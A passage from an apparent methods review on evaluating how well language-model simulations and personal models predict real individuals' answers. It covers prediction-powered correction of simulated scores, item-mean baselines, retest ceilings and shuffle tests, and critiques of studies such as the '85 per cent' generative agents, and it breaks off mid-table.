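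Twelve of the 21 test-takers were Chinese college students and nine were language models. Over all 21, the average accuracy was 79 per cent and the average Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.66. Huang gives neither figure for the students alone. The accuracies for the four dimensions correspond to 66 correct verdicts out of 84. If all 36 verdicts on the language models were correct, the system was right about the students in 30 cases out of 48, or 63 per cent. If it was right about every student, it did no better than a coin on the language models. (Huang's separate count of matching dimensions per test-taker adds up to 63 correct verdicts, which would lower the bottom of the range for the students to 56 per cent.)

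The photo questions had a larger simulated share, at 80 per cent. Huang wanted to keep only photo pairs that elicited the same choice as the written question they replaced, and set a threshold of 66 per cent agreement. Each pair's score combined the answers of ten volunteers with 40 simulated evaluations. Since 34 agreements out of 50 were enough, a pair could pass even if none of the volunteers had answered the two versions alike. Nine of the thirteen pairs passed.

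Huang is open about the make-up of both groups and calls the evidence preliminary. Huang says the simulated test-takers were meant to cover more personality types and stress-test the system, while the students were meant to be the main reference. Separate scores for each group would have served both purposes better, and the data to compute them already existed.

This kind of pooling seems uncommon. The comparison of human and simulated participants in a writing-style task kept the two groups separate, so it could find that their results diverged. *The Average Patient* (2026) uses simulated respondents only for training. The task is to predict, from the first eight answers to a nine-question depression questionnaire, whether a respondent reports the ninth symptom, thoughts of death or self-harm. The researchers trained the screening model either on simulated patients or on real respondents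 to an American health survey from 2005 to 2012, then tested it only on real respondents from 2013 to 2023. They also trained it on real samples of the same size as the simulated ones, so that the amount of data could not explain a difference. A poor simulation can lower the model's score, but the answers used to score it all come from real people.

Most studies test only on simulated users, so $p = 1$ and the score does not depend on accuracy on real people.

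### Correcting the simulated average with real answers

Keeping the two groups separate solves the problem of interpretation, but the large simulated sample then contributes nothing to the estimate for real people. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) shows how to combine a few real measurements with many predictions without letting errors in the predictions bias the result. *The Mixed Subjects Design* (Broska, Howes and van Loon, 2025) applies and extends the method for studies of human behaviour, treating human answers as the gold standard and a language model's answers as observations that may or may not be informative.

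Suppose the aim is to estimate a personal model's accuracy on real people. A case is one person and one item, and for simplicity each person contributes one case. The researcher needs two samples:

- $n$ paired cases, with an answer from the real person and one from the simulated counterpart. $Y_i$ is 1 if the personal model predicted the real answer in case $i$ and 0 if it did not. $f_i$ is 1 if the same prediction matches the simulated answer, and otherwise 0.
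- $N$ further cases with a simulated answer only, for which $\tilde{f}_j$ is 1 or 0 in the same way.

The quantity of interest is $\theta = \mathbb{E}[Y]$, the true accuracy on real people. Adding and subtracting the accuracy on simulated answers changes nothing:

$$\theta = \mathbb{E}[f] + \mathbb{E}[Y - f]$$

The large simulated sample can estimate the first expectation and the paired cases the second, which gives the corrected estimate

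$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\tilde f_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i - f_i)$$

The corrected estimate is the average score on simulated answers plus the average gap, real minus simulated, on the paired cases. Suppose a model matches 90 per cent of 10,000 simulated answers, and on 200 paired cases it matches 88 per cent of the simulated answers and 59 per cent of the real ones. The gap is −29 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 61 per cent. This is higher than the 59 per cent from the real answers alone because the paired cases were slightly harder than average to predict for simulated answers, and so were probably a little harder for real answers too.

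The simulation's average error appears once in the simulated average and again, with the opposite sign, in the gap, so the two cancel. The estimate is therefore right on average even if the simulation is systematically wrong. The error did not cancel in the mixed score of 84 per cent, and collecting more simulated judgements would only have moved that score further from the truth.

The two sums come from separate samples, so their variances add:

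$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta) = \frac{\sigma_f^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_{Y-f}^2}{n}, \qquad \sigma_{Y-f}^2 = \sigma_Y^2 + \sigma_f^2 - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(Y,f)$$

With a very large $N$, only the gap's variance matters. Using the real answers alone would give a variance of $\sigma_Y^2/n$, so the correction helps only if the gap varies less than the real outcomes do, which isn't guaranteed. A right-or-wrong outcome with accuracy $a$ has variance $a(1-a)$. If accuracy is 60 per cent for real respondents and 90 per cent for simulated ones, and the correlation between $Y$ and $f$ is 0.2, the variance of the gap is 0.27, against 0.24 for the real outcomes. The corrected estimate from 200 real cases would then be only as precise as an estimate from about 177 real cases alone, so the researcher would do better to leave out the simulation.

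### How much the simulated cases are worth

*PPI++* (2023) removes this risk by giving the simulated answers an adjustable weight $\lambda$:

$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \bar Y + \lambda\,\big(\bar f_{\text{sim}} - \bar f\big)$$

$\bar Y$ and $\bar f$ are the averages of $Y_i$ and $f_i$ over the paired cases, and $\bar f_{\text{sim}}$ is the average of $\tilde f_j$ over the simulated-only cases. A weight of 1 gives the estimate above, and a weight of 0 ignores the simulation. The bracket is zero on average, so any fixed weight leaves the estimate unbiased and the researcher can choose whichever gives the smallest variance. That variance is

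$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta_\lambda) = \frac{1}{n}\Big[\sigma_Y^2 - 2\lambda\,\mathrm{Cov}(Y,f) + \big(1+\tfrac{n}{N}\big)\,\lambda^2\sigma_f^2\Big]$$

Setting its derivative with respect to $\lambda$ to zero gives the best weight, and putting that weight back in gives the smallest variance:

$$\lambda^* = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(Y,f)}{(1+n/N)\,\sigma_f^2}, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta_{\lambda^*}) = \frac{\sigma_Y^2}{n}\left(1-\rho^2\,\frac{N}{n+N}\right)$$

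Here $\rho$ is the correlation between $Y$ and $f$. As the number of simulated cases $N$ grows without limit, $N/(n+N)$ approaches 1, and $n$ real cases combined with the simulated ones give an estimate as precise as $n/(1-\rho^2)$ real cases would alone. The table applies this to 200 real cases.

| Correlation between real and simulated outcomes | Worth with 1,000 simulated cases | Worth with unlimited simulated cases |
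|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 207 | 208 |
| 0.5 | 253 | 267 |
| 0.7 | 338 | 392 |
| 0.9 | 615 | 1,053 |

At a correlation of 0.2, an infinite supply of simulated respondents is worth as much as eight real people. Chen, Guo and Li (2026) point out in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* that no formula can do better when both outcomes are yes-or-no.

Right-or-wrong outcomes also limit the correlation if the two accuracies are far apart. If accuracy is 60 per cent on real people and 90 per cent on simulated ones, the correlation is at most 0.41, which it reaches when every correct prediction of a real answer is also correct for its simulated counterpart. Adding the simulation then gives 200 real cases the precision of at most 240. So a simulation that makes the personal model look much better than it is can't add much precision either.

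Applications to human behaviour have produced modest gains. Hullman and colleagues report that Broska and his co-authors combined 10,000 human decisions in moral dilemmas with 100,000 predicted by a language model, and that the combined data were as informative as at most 11,275 human decisions. By the formula above, that gain corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35. Another application, to two large social surveys with 100 human responses as the reference, produced a gain of up to 14 per cent. Better simulators may increase these gains, but people's inconsistency limits how much.

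Small gains can still be worth paying for when predictions cost almost nothing. In *Introduction to Mixed-Subjects Designs with the mixedsubjects Package*, van Loon and Kanopka (2026) plan a $5,000 experiment in which each human response costs $5 and each prediction costs one cent. Instead of 1,000 people, their software recommends 970 people and 7,500 additional simulated cases, so 97 per cent of the money still goes on people. This design is expected to be about as precise as an experiment with 1,900 people alone. But van Loon and Kanopka generated the example data so that predictions and outcomes correlate at roughly 0.64 to 0.77, much more closely than in the moral dilemmas.

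Hullman and colleagues question whether simulated respondents are still useful once a researcher has enough real answers to measure the simulation's bias reliably, since those answers may be enough on their own. For a test of personal models, I expect this to depend on the cost of recruitment, because the correction always requires some real people.

### Conditions for a valid correction

The paired cases have to be a random sample from the same population as the simulated-only cases, or the researcher has to reweight them to match that population. If the real answers all come from online volunteers while the simulated respondents represent a whole country, the researcher has measured the gap only for online volunteers.

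The simulator must also be independent of the real answers used to correct it. If a twin's prompt accidentally contains its owner's answers to the paired items, the twin copies them and the gap on the paired cases nearly vanishes. The correction then barely changes the simulated average, even though the simulated-only cases, which have no real answers to copy, are as inaccurate as before. Trying many simulator configurations and keeping the one that best fits the paired cases also weakens the independence somewhat, so it is better to choose the configuration on a separate pilot sample. The weight $\lambda$ needs similar care, and van Loon and Kanopka recommend estimating it on one part of the real data and applying it to another.

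When each person contributes several judgements, the variance should be estimated with the clustered bootstrap. Applying the correction separately to different kinds of case can also help. *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Effective Hybrid Evaluation of Language Models* finds that dividing the data into groups can considerably improve the estimate of a language model's average performance. Contested and uncontested items are natural groups here, because a simulator may be reliable on one and poor on the other.

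The researcher can compare two personal models by applying the same correction to the difference between their scores. In the example of methods A and B, A leads by 6 points on simulated respondents and trails by 8 on real ones. The gap between the real and simulated differences is therefore −14 points, and the corrected difference is $6 - 14 = -8$, which puts B ahead whatever the share of simulated respondents.

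The number of real people needed depends on how often the methods differ. If exactly one of them is right on 30 per cent of real judgements, the standard formula that Chen and colleagues use gives a sample of about 360 people, with one judgement each, for an 80 per cent chance of detecting an eight-point difference in accuracy at the 5 per cent significance level. How much simulated respondents reduce this number depends on how well the simulation reproduces the difference between the methods from case to case, which can be much harder or easier than reproducing the accuracy of either. If the real and simulated differences correlate at 0.3, a large simulated sample reduces the requirement to about 330 people.

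## Which baselines and ceilings show that a model has learned the person?

A model can score well on real people without having learned anything about them as individuals. In the kidney study's fixed scenarios, always naming the more popular patient matched most answers. Similarly, when people answer with a number, predicting the *item mean* (the average human answer to an item) for everybody gives small errors wherever people broadly agree.

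The item-mean baseline uses the mean of other people's answers to an item to predict a person's answer. Excluding the person's own answer keeps it from influencing the prediction. For items with unordered options, the baseline uses the most common answer instead of the mean.

Measuring correlation instead of error doesn't remove the problem. If a researcher correlates one person's answers to many questions with predicted answers, using the item means as the predictions will again do well, because nearly everyone gives higher answers to some questions than to others. To test whether a model can tell people apart, the researcher has to remove the item mean first.

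### The four parts of an answer

Suppose three people rate how acceptable three acts are, from 0 (never) to 100 (always). Each answer is the sum of four parts:

$$\text{answer} = \text{item mean} + \text{person signal} + \text{person-by-item signal} + \text{noise}$$

The table gives invented answers in that order.

| | Telling a white lie | Breaking a promise to help a stranger | Reporting a colleague's small theft |
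|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 65 + 10 + 20 + 0 = 95 | 50 + 10 − 10 + 5 = 55 | 30 + 10 − 10 − 5 = 25 |
| Ben | 65 + 0 − 10 − 5 = 50 | 50 + 0 + 20 + 0 = 70 | 30 + 0 − 10 + 5 = 25 |
| Cleo | 65 − 10 − 10 + 5 = 50 | 50 − 10 − 10 − 5 = 25 | 30 − 10 + 20 + 0 = 40 |

The last three parts add up to the *deviation*, a person's answer minus the item mean. Ana's ratings average 10 points above the item means, and this is her person signal. She rates white lies another 20 points higher than that tendency would predict. This is *person-by-item signal*, the stable part of a deviation that is specific to one person on one item. Noise is the part that would change if she answered again next month. If the noise on the promise changed from +5 to −5, she would rate it 45 instead of 55.

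Predicting 65, 50 and 30 for all three people gives an average error of only 14 points, even though it can't distinguish Ana from Cleo. A model that had learned only who rates high and who rates low would explain a little under a quarter of the variance in the deviations. About another 70 per cent is person-by-item signal, and the rest is noise.

### The item mean against the language model

*Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) reviewed 77 papers that propose, use or test language models as stand-ins for people. Of these, 52 were empirical and supported the practice. By the review's criteria, 35 of the 52 checked only averages or other group-level results, and 11 also checked how the answers were distributed. Only six compared predictions with each participant's own answers to several questions, and none of the six reported the item-mean baseline.

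Ahn and colleagues therefore made the comparison themselves on four public datasets:

- Twin-2K-500, in which 2,058 people answered more than 500 questions over four waves.
- The digital-twin megastudy, which drew new studies' participants from the same pool.
- ANES, a survey of American voters from 2016.
- SocSci210, a collection of 210 social-science experiments.

They scored predictions that the original researchers had released, except for SocSci210, where they ran the released model themselves.

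| Dataset | Language model | Accuracy of the language model | Accuracy of the item mean | Squared correlation with deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Megastudy | GPT-4.1 | 75.8 | 76.9 | 4.4% |
| Twin-2K-500 | GPT-4.1-mini | 72.7 | 75.6 | 5.3% |
| ANES | GPT-3 | 75.3 | 76.6 | 10.8% |
| SocSci210 | Qwen2.5-14B, fine-tuned on other experiments | 71.4 | 73.3 | 1.8% |

On these accuracy scales, 100 means exact agreement. The definition of accuracy differs between datasets, so only the two accuracies in the same row are comparable. The item mean has the higher accuracy in all four rows, by 1.1 to 2.9 points. It also correlates better with participants' own answers across questions. Among megastudy participants with at least ten suitable items, the correlation was 0.42 for other people's average answers and 0.35 for GPT-4.1.

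To calculate the last column, Ahn and colleagues subtracted the human mean for each item from both the person's answer and the prediction, correlated the two deviations over all person-item pairs, and squared the result. The megastudy's 4.4 per cent corresponds to a correlation of 0.21. ANES has the highest figure, but that figure covers only four items and depends heavily on two of them. Item by item, the model explained 21 per cent of the variance in ideology and 19 per cent in party identification, but almost none in patriotism.

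It may seem odd that a model with information about the person loses to a baseline with none. One reason is that the language model has to guess the item means, while the baseline calculates them from human answers. Another is that its predictions differ too much between people for how little it knows about them. Suppose a model gets the item means right, its predictions for an item vary $k$ times as much as the human answers, and its deviations correlate with the human ones at $r$. Its squared error, as a multiple of the baseline's, is then

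$$1 + k^2 - 2kr$$

This is below 1 only if $k$ is less than $2r$. In the megastudy, the median $k$ was 0.63. With the predictions centred on their own item means, $r$ was about 0.24, so $k$ would have had to be below 0.48. A model can therefore lose to the baseline even if its predictions contain some information about individuals, so a researcher also needs the correlation between deviations. The rule is exact for squared error but only a guide for the absolute errors behind the accuracies in the table.

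The baseline also uses human answers to the item it predicts, which some researchers consider an unfair advantage. Jia and colleagues left majority answers out of their comparison for this reason. Their objection is reasonable when the claim is that a model can predict answers to questions nobody has answered yet. A better baseline for that claim is the same language model with an empty persona, which shows how well it can predict people in general. When the claim is that the model has learned about the individual, the item mean is the right baseline because it lacks only information about that individual.

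### The retest ceiling

A squared correlation of 5 per cent would be less disappointing if most of a deviation were noise, since no model can predict noise. Separating noise from stable signal requires two answers by the same person to the same item. Twin-2K-500 repeated 88 of its questions, and Ahn and colleagues used 49 items with ordered scales that participants had answered twice, typically about four weeks apart.

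Write a deviation as $d = s + e$, where $s$ is the stable signal and $e$ the noise. If the noise on one occasion is unrelated to the noise on the other, only $s$ can make the two deviations similar. If the variances are also the same on both occasions, the correlation between the deviations is

$$r_{tt} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(s)}{\mathrm{Var}(s) + \mathrm{Var}(e)}$$

In Twin-2K-500 it was 0.612, so 61.2 per cent of the variance in deviations was stable. A prediction $f$ that a model makes without seeing the target answer can't correlate with that answer's noise. It follows that

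$$\mathrm{Corr}(d, f)^2 \le \frac{\mathrm{Var}(s)}{\mathrm{Var}(d)} = 0.612$$

The *retest ceiling* is the best score possible given how consistently people repeat their own answers. GPT-4.1-mini scored 5.3 per cent, about a twelfth of that ceiling, so most of what the model missed was predictable in principle.

Even a person's own earlier answer doesn't reach the ceiling, because it contains noise too. Its squared correlation with the later answer is $0.612^2$, or about 37 per cent. A model that estimated someone's stable opinions from many noisy answers could therefore predict her next answer better than her previous answer to the same question does.

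Ahn and colleagues then split the 61.2 percentage points of stable signal into 54.8 points of person-by-item signal and 6.4 points of person signal. GPT-4.1-mini recovered roughly a third of the person signal but only a tenth of the person-by-item signal. Predictions based on the participants' earlier answers, which the model did not have, recovered 58 per cent of the person-by-item signal.

The model did much better on the ten items that asked participants how strongly they supported various policies. On these, the person-by-item signal made up 55.7 per cent of the variance in deviations, and the model recovered 13.4 points of it. On the 29 items outside the policy task, the signal was nearly as large, at 49.7 per cent, but the model recovered only 0.4 points. Political opinions are closely related to one another and to the demographic details in a persona, which may explain the difference.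 A persona is less likely to contain anything relevant to a particular experimental task.

The 61.2 per cent applies to these 49 items and an interval of about four weeks. Over a year, people's answers would probably be less consistent, which would lower the ceiling. The megastudy asked each question only once, so Ahn and colleagues could not measure its ceiling and used the Twin-2K-500 figure instead. Assuming the same ceiling, GPT-4.1 recovered 9 per cent of the megastudy's person-by-item signal, but the megastudy's true ceiling could be higher or lower.

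### Longer personas, other models and fine-tuning

The obvious remedy is to tell the model more about the person. In the megastudy, the original researchers had tried GPT-4.1 with several personas, and the squared correlation with deviations rose with the amount of information:

| Persona | Approximate length in tokens | Squared correlation with deviations | Person-by-item signal recovered (percentage points) |
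|---|---|---|---|
| None, only task instructions | 50 | 0.10% | 0.21 |
| Demographics | 120 | 2.19% | 3.11 |
| Summary of psychological measures | 500 | 2.50% | 2.46 |
| Full survey record | 2,100 | 4.44% | 4.31 |

The last two columns come from separate calculations, so one can exceed the other. About 70 tokens of demographic details raised the squared correlation by two points, and nearly 2,000 more tokens raised it by another two. The full record was clearly better than demographics alone, but it left about nine tenths of the estimated person-by-item signal unexplained.

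Other language models did no better with the full record. GPT-5, DeepSeek, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro scored between 2.2 and 3.4 per cent. Developers have since released stronger models, which may score higher.

To check whether the survey records contained more information than the language models extracted, Ahn and colleagues fitted a ridge regression for each item. Ridge regression is linear regression that penalises large coefficients, which helps when there are many predictors. Each regression was fitted to some participants' records and their deviations on the item, then used to predict the deviations of people outside the training data. The regressions scored 9.0 per cent in the megastudy and 15.4 per cent in Twin-2K-500, respectively two and three times the language models' scores.

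The regression had an advantage because the language models saw nobody's answers to the target item. Still, its result shows that the records held information the language models didn't use. Even the regression's score of 15.4 per cent was only a quarter of the retest ceiling. The rest of the stable signal may be missing from the records, or present in a form that a linear model can't detect.

Fine-tuning on human answers reduced recovery of the person-by-item signal in both datasets where Ahn and colleagues could compare a fine-tuned model with its original. Recovery fell from 4.3 to 1.7 percentage points in the megastudy and from 5.7 to 0.5 in Twin-2K-500. In the megastudy, the spread of predictions on a typical item rose from 63 to 93 per cent of the human spread, but the fine-tuned model matched answers to the right people less well. Its item means also became less accurate.

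Fine-tuned models can also appear to have learned the person when they are tested on studies from their training data. For SocSci210, the original researchers had fine-tuned a model on the answers from 170 studies and held out 40. Its squared correlation with deviations was 7.6 per cent on the training studies and 0.7 per cent on the held-out ones. An untuned GPT-4o-mini scored 1.5 and 1.8 per cent on the same two sets. A variant trained on pairs of better and worse answers, the one in the table of four datasets, scored 3.7 per cent on the training studies but 1.8 per cent on the held-out ones, the same as the untuned GPT-4o-mini.

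### Shuffling people and comparing with a pooled model

A shuffle test checks whether a model's predictions fit the people they were made for. The researcher keeps everyone's real answers in place and randomly reassigns the predictions among them, so that Ben might get the predictions made for Cleo. For items that everyone answered, this doesn't change the average or spread of the predictions. If the score doesn't change either, the predictions fit their own targets no better than they fit other people.

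In the megastudy, Ahn and colleagues reassigned GPT-4.1's predictions among participants in the same study 10,000 times. The squared correlation with deviations fell from 4.44 per cent to an average of 0.002 per cent, and never exceeded 0.036 per cent. GPT-4.1 had therefore learned something from the personas. But a shuffle test can only show that the predictions contain some person-specific information, and with more than 100,000 person-item pairs, even a very weak signal will pass.

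A model may also pass the shuffling test by learning about groups. If it has learned only that conservatives and liberals answer differently, shuffling predictions across all participants will still lower its score. A stricter test would shuffle predictions only among people of similar age, gender and politics, so that any remaining drop must come from something more specific than those traits.

The item mean and this kind of shuffling both require several people to answer the same item, which seldom happens in PRISM or with the random kidney pairs. In such data, a pooled model replaces the item mean, because it can predict the popular answer to a new item from the item's features. The pooled model must have the same training judgements, architecture and tuning as the personal one, and lack only the information about who is judging, because a badly trained pooled model would make the personal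 model look better than it is.

For these data, the shuffle test also needs a small change: the researcher gives the personal model another user's vector or past choices and has it predict the same items again, instead of moving finished predictions. This doesn't replace the comparison with a pooled model, because a stranger's preferences can make predictions worse than the pooled model's. Suppose a personal model is right 65 per cent of the time with the correct user's data and 55 per cent with a stranger's, while the pooled model is right 60 per cent of the time. Shuffling lowers accuracy by ten percentage points, but personalisation improves on the pooled model by only five.

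### Normalised accuracy and the "85 per cent" agents

*Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known attempt to measure a model against people's own consistency. The study simulated 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewer spoke with each of them for about two hours about their lives and opinions. The participants then answered the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running American survey of attitudes and circumstances, completed a personality questionnaire, and played several economic games. Two weeks later, they repeated everything except the interview. Each participant's digital twin, or "agent", had the whole interview transcript in its prompt.

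On 177 GSS questions, the agents matched 68.85 per cent of the participants' answers. The participants themselves gave the same answer two weeks later 81.25 per cent of the time. Park and colleagues divided the first figure by the second and called the result *normalised accuracy*:

$$\frac{68.85}{81.25} \approx 0.85$$

(They did the division for each participant and then averaged the results, which also gives 0.85.) This ratio is the source of the claim that the agents replicate people's answers "85 per cent as accurately" as people replicate their own. It doesn't mean that the agents got 85 per cent of the answers right.

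The reason to divide a model's score by the participant's self-consistency is that the raw score counts the participant's inconsistency as the model's error. Park and colleagues argue that how accurately anyone can simulate a person depends on how stable that person's answers are. They also checked whether their participants were unusually inconsistent, which would have made the benchmark too easy. For 108 of 131 comparable questions, consistency over two weeks was higher than the reliability that other researchers had estimated from GSS panels with two years between interviews, so the benchmark was probably not too easy. PRISM-X also measures participants' self-consistency.

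But the ratio can be high simply because people answer inconsistently. If someone flips a coin on every two-way question, she will repeat about half of her answers, and any model will match about half of them, so its normalised accuracy for her is about 1. A sample of careless respondents can therefore raise the ratio even though it gives a model less to learn.

Normalised accuracy can also exceed 1. If a person gives her usual answer to a two-way question 90 per cent of the time, two of her answers to it will agree with probability $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$. A model that always predicted her usual answer would be right 90 per cent of the time, for a normalised accuracy of $0.9 / 0.82 \approx 1.10$. So the agents, at 0.85, may be further from the best possible score than they appear.

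The biggest omission is a baseline. Random guessing would have been right on 27 per cent of these questions, which is 0.33 after the division, and choosing the most common answer to each question would have done much better. In Ahn and colleagues' reconstruction of the Twin-2K-500 evaluation, the language model reached 89.0 per cent of retest accuracy, less than the 92.6 per cent reached by the item mean.

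Park and colleagues have since filled this gap. They reran the simulations with a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and retitled the paper *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. They also removed 27 GSS questions that closely resembled interview questions. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the raw accuracies. In the final column, guessing the most common answer scores 0 and matching the participants' own consistency scores 100.

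| Prediction | Raw accuracy | As a percentage of retest accuracy | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer for everyone | 59.3 | 75 | 0 |
| Model with demographics | 60.4 | 76 | 5 |
| Model with interview | 69.4 | 87 | 50 |
| Model with interview and survey answers | 72.8 | 92 | 67 |
| Participants' own answers two weeks apart | 79.5 | 100 | 100 |

A model that knows only someone's demographics scores 76 per cent, but always predicting the most common answer scores nearly as well without using any information about the person. With the interview and survey answers, the model scores 13.5 points higher than the most common answer. This is a much better result than in any of Ahn and colleagues' four datasets, and it shows that a language model can learn a good deal about an individual. Five of the researchers have founded or hold equity in companies that simulate people,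 though they collected the data before those companies existed.

Another of their checks supports the same conclusion. For 200 participants, they compared each simulation with a generic one that had no information about the person. The simulation with only demographics matched the generic one 75 per cent of the time and the real person 61 per cent of the time. When the simulation had the interview and survey answers, it matched the generic one 64 per cent of the time and the real person 73 per cent.

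The improvement over Ahn and colleagues' results may come partly from the newer model and partly from the questions. Many GSS questions concern work, religion or family, which people naturally describe in an interview about their lives. Park and colleagues estimate that the interviews explicitly contain the answer to about one question in ten and give some basis for inferring the answer to another four in ten. The survey answers in the prompt also include answers to other GSS questions.

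The advantage disappeared in the economic games, which are further removed from anything in the prompts. On a scale from 0 to 1, predicting the average choice for everyone gave a mean error of 0.28, and the participants' own choices differed by 0.21 between the two occasions. Prompted models had errors of 0.27 to 0.29, whatever information about the person they were given. A smaller language model that the researchers fine-tuned on participants' answers had the lowest error, 0.24, but it achieved this by giving nearly everyone the same answer.

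## How well do current models predict real individuals?

Park and colleagues' simulations beat always predicting the most common answer by 13.5 points, but each prompt contained the transcript of a two-hour interview and a long list of survey answers. Most researchers who test models on real people have less information about each person. Some have only age, sex and education, while others have a few earlier judgements or a survey record. More information generally improves the predictions, but often by only a few percentage points, and in several studies a simple rule predicts as well without a language model.

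### Demographic details alone

*When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) tested how well four language models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, predict a person's answers from demographic details. Ten questions came from the General Social Survey, on topics such as gun permits and confidence in banks, and sixteen came from the World Values Survey, which asks people around the world about religion, politics and morality. The models saw each respondent's age, sex, education and a few other details, but none of their other answers. The details also included political views and party for Americans, and country for the World Values Survey. Each question had about 100 respondents, most of whom contributed a single judgement, so the results are averages over people and don't show how well the models predict any particular person.

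The baselines used no language model and no personal data beyond the same demographic details. Chen and colleagues fitted them to half of the survey's respondents and tested them on people from the other half. The main baseline was a lookup table. For an American, it found people with the same education, race, sex and political views and predicted their most common answer. If there were fewer than twenty such people, it matched on education and race only, and if that failed, it predicted the most common answer overall.

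On the General Social Survey, the best language model and the lookup table were both right 58.9 per cent of the time, and a logistic regression was right 62.2 per cent of the time. On the World Values Survey, the language models were right between 17.0 and 27.7 per cent of the time and the lookup table about 39 per cent. Many of those questions have ten-point scales, which makes answers hard to match exactly, but the lookup table still did better when near misses got credit. The language models' single answers were off by at least 1.83 points on average, and the lookup table's by 1.74.

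The lookup table, like the item mean in Ahn and colleagues' comparison, has the advantage of other people's answers to the same question. But it uses no more information about the respondent than the language model does. So these models predicted individuals from demographic details less accurately than a table of real answers did.

### A few earlier judgements

He, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONAJUDGE*, gave language models examples of each person's own judgements. The 32 participants were professional annotators who compared pairs of chatbot replies. In one task they chose the more helpful reply and in the other the more harmless one, and they could always answer "neutral". Each task had 21 annotators, and ten people did both. Each annotator judged 100 pairs per task. He and colleagues split the judgements within each person, keeping 60 of every 100 for testing and drawing the examples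 from the other 40.

Each prompt contained one, two, four or eight examples. Some prompts showed only the judgements, while others added one or both of the annotator's spoken explanation and a log of her clicks, scrolling and mouse movements. With four language models, this made 64 configurations. Each configuration first predicted whether the annotator would prefer either reply and then, if so, which one.

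Averaged over all 64, accuracy was 48.0 per cent on harmlessness and 51.0 per cent on helpfulness. The same language models without any examples scored 45.2 and 49.6 per cent, and random choice among the three labels would score 33.3. The content of the examples made a clear difference:

| Examples in the prompt | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.2 | 49.6 |
| Judgements | 48.9 | 50.1 |
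| Judgements and activity log | 45.7 | 49.2 |
| Judgements and explanations | 50.5 | 53.7 |
| Judgements, log and explanations | 46.9 | 51.0 |

The explanations helped most, probably because a choice alone doesn't show what the annotator cared about. Annotators recorded them afterwards while watching a replay of their own session, which took about five minutes per pair, compared with less than one for the judgement itself. An annotator could have judged five more pairs in that time, but a few more judgements in the prompt might not have made up for missing explanations, since accuracy hardly rose between four and eight examples.

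He and colleagues recommend giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet eight explained judgements as examples. With these, it scored 58.1 per cent on harmlessness and 55.8 on helpfulness, which is 9.9 and 5.8 points more than without examples. These gains are probably too high, because they chose this configuration from 64 using the same test judgements they used to score it. All configurations with explanations and no activity log gained an average of 5.3 and 4.1 points, which are safer estimates.

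Examples could also improve predictions by showing the model what the task looks like, whoever made the judgements. To control for this, He and colleagues took predictions the same model had made from another annotator's examples, of the same type and number, and scored them against the first annotator's answers. Accuracy on harmlessness was 47.7 per cent with the annotator's own examples and 45.0 per cent with someone else's. On helpfulness, it was 51.5 and 47.1 per cent. These figures cover the 84 per cent of cases in which the comparison was possible. The models therefore did use something specific to the person. On helpfulness, however, someone else's examples seem to have made predictions worse than no examples, and this accounts for more than half of the 4.4-point difference.

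An even simpler personal model always predicts the label that the annotator has used most often. On harmlessness, this rule beat the average configuration by 1.9 points. On helpfulness it did 4.2 points worse, but with only 21 annotators that difference could be due to chance. The choice of examples may have put the language models at a disadvantage. For the first step, He and colleagues balanced neutral judgements against the rest, so an annotator who was neutral a fifth of the time looked much like one who was neutral half of the time. This hid how often each annotator chose neutral, and the simple rule relies on habits of that kind.

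The researchers also looked at judgements in which an annotator disagreed with the majority of the three people who judged the pair. These made up 20.2 per cent of judgements on harmlessness and 23.3 per cent on helpfulness, and the models predicted 36.7 and 36.0 per cent of them correctly. He and colleagues count this as evidence of individual prediction, because a rule that follows the majority would get none of them right. But random choice would get a third right, so this part of the evidence is weak.

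### Why some annotators are easier to predict

Accuracy for individual annotators ranged from 37.5 to 56.5 per cent on harmlessness and from 38.6 to 65.5 per cent on helpfulness. Some of this spread is noise, because each annotator had only sixty test judgements, but accuracy was also related to how people judged.

Annotators who often chose "neutral" were harder to predict, especially on helpfulness, where the correlation between an annotator's share of neutral answers and the models' accuracy was −0.89. On harmlessness it was only −0.27. People may answer "neutral" because both replies are good, both are bad, or they can't decide, and the label doesn't distinguish these cases.

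Annotators who often disagreed with the others were also harder to predict, with correlations of −0.46 on harmlessness and −0.68 on helpfulness. This would be expected if a language model starts from the conventional answer and a few examples move it only slightly. A personal model is then least accurate for the people to whom it would be most useful.

Among the ten annotators who did both tasks, those who often chose neutral in one tended to do so in the other (correlation 0.73). How predictable they were in one task was much less correlated with how predictable they were in the other (0.18). Ten people are too few for a firm conclusion, but the result is a reason not to label someone "hard to predict" based on one task.

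Ordinary chatbot users seldom explain their choices, so Ryan and colleagues' method, SynthesizeMe, uses guessed reasons. The resulting prompts improved a language model's accuracy in predicting real choices from Chatbot Arena by 4.4 per cent. Real explanations produced a similar gain in He and colleagues' study, though the Chatbot Arena test set is small.

### Hundreds of survey answers

Long surveys provide far more information about each person. In *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?*, Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues (2024) converted 253 World Values Survey questions into statements a respondent might make, such as "I don't believe in life after death". The resulting dataset, IndieValueCatalog, covers about 93,000 people. Its broad version mostly records which side of a question each person takes, while its fine version also records how strongly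 they agree.

Jiang and colleagues tested language models on 800 people. Each model received up to 200 of a person's statements and chose the statement that person was most likely to make on each of 39 other questions. They repeated this with three different sets of 39 questions. Without further training, language models from 2024 averaged between 55 and 65 per cent accuracy on the broad version of the test. The table gives accuracies in per cent for GPT-4o, the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B before and after training, and two rules that need no language model.

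| Predictor | Broad version | Fine version |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 45.4 | 27.9 |
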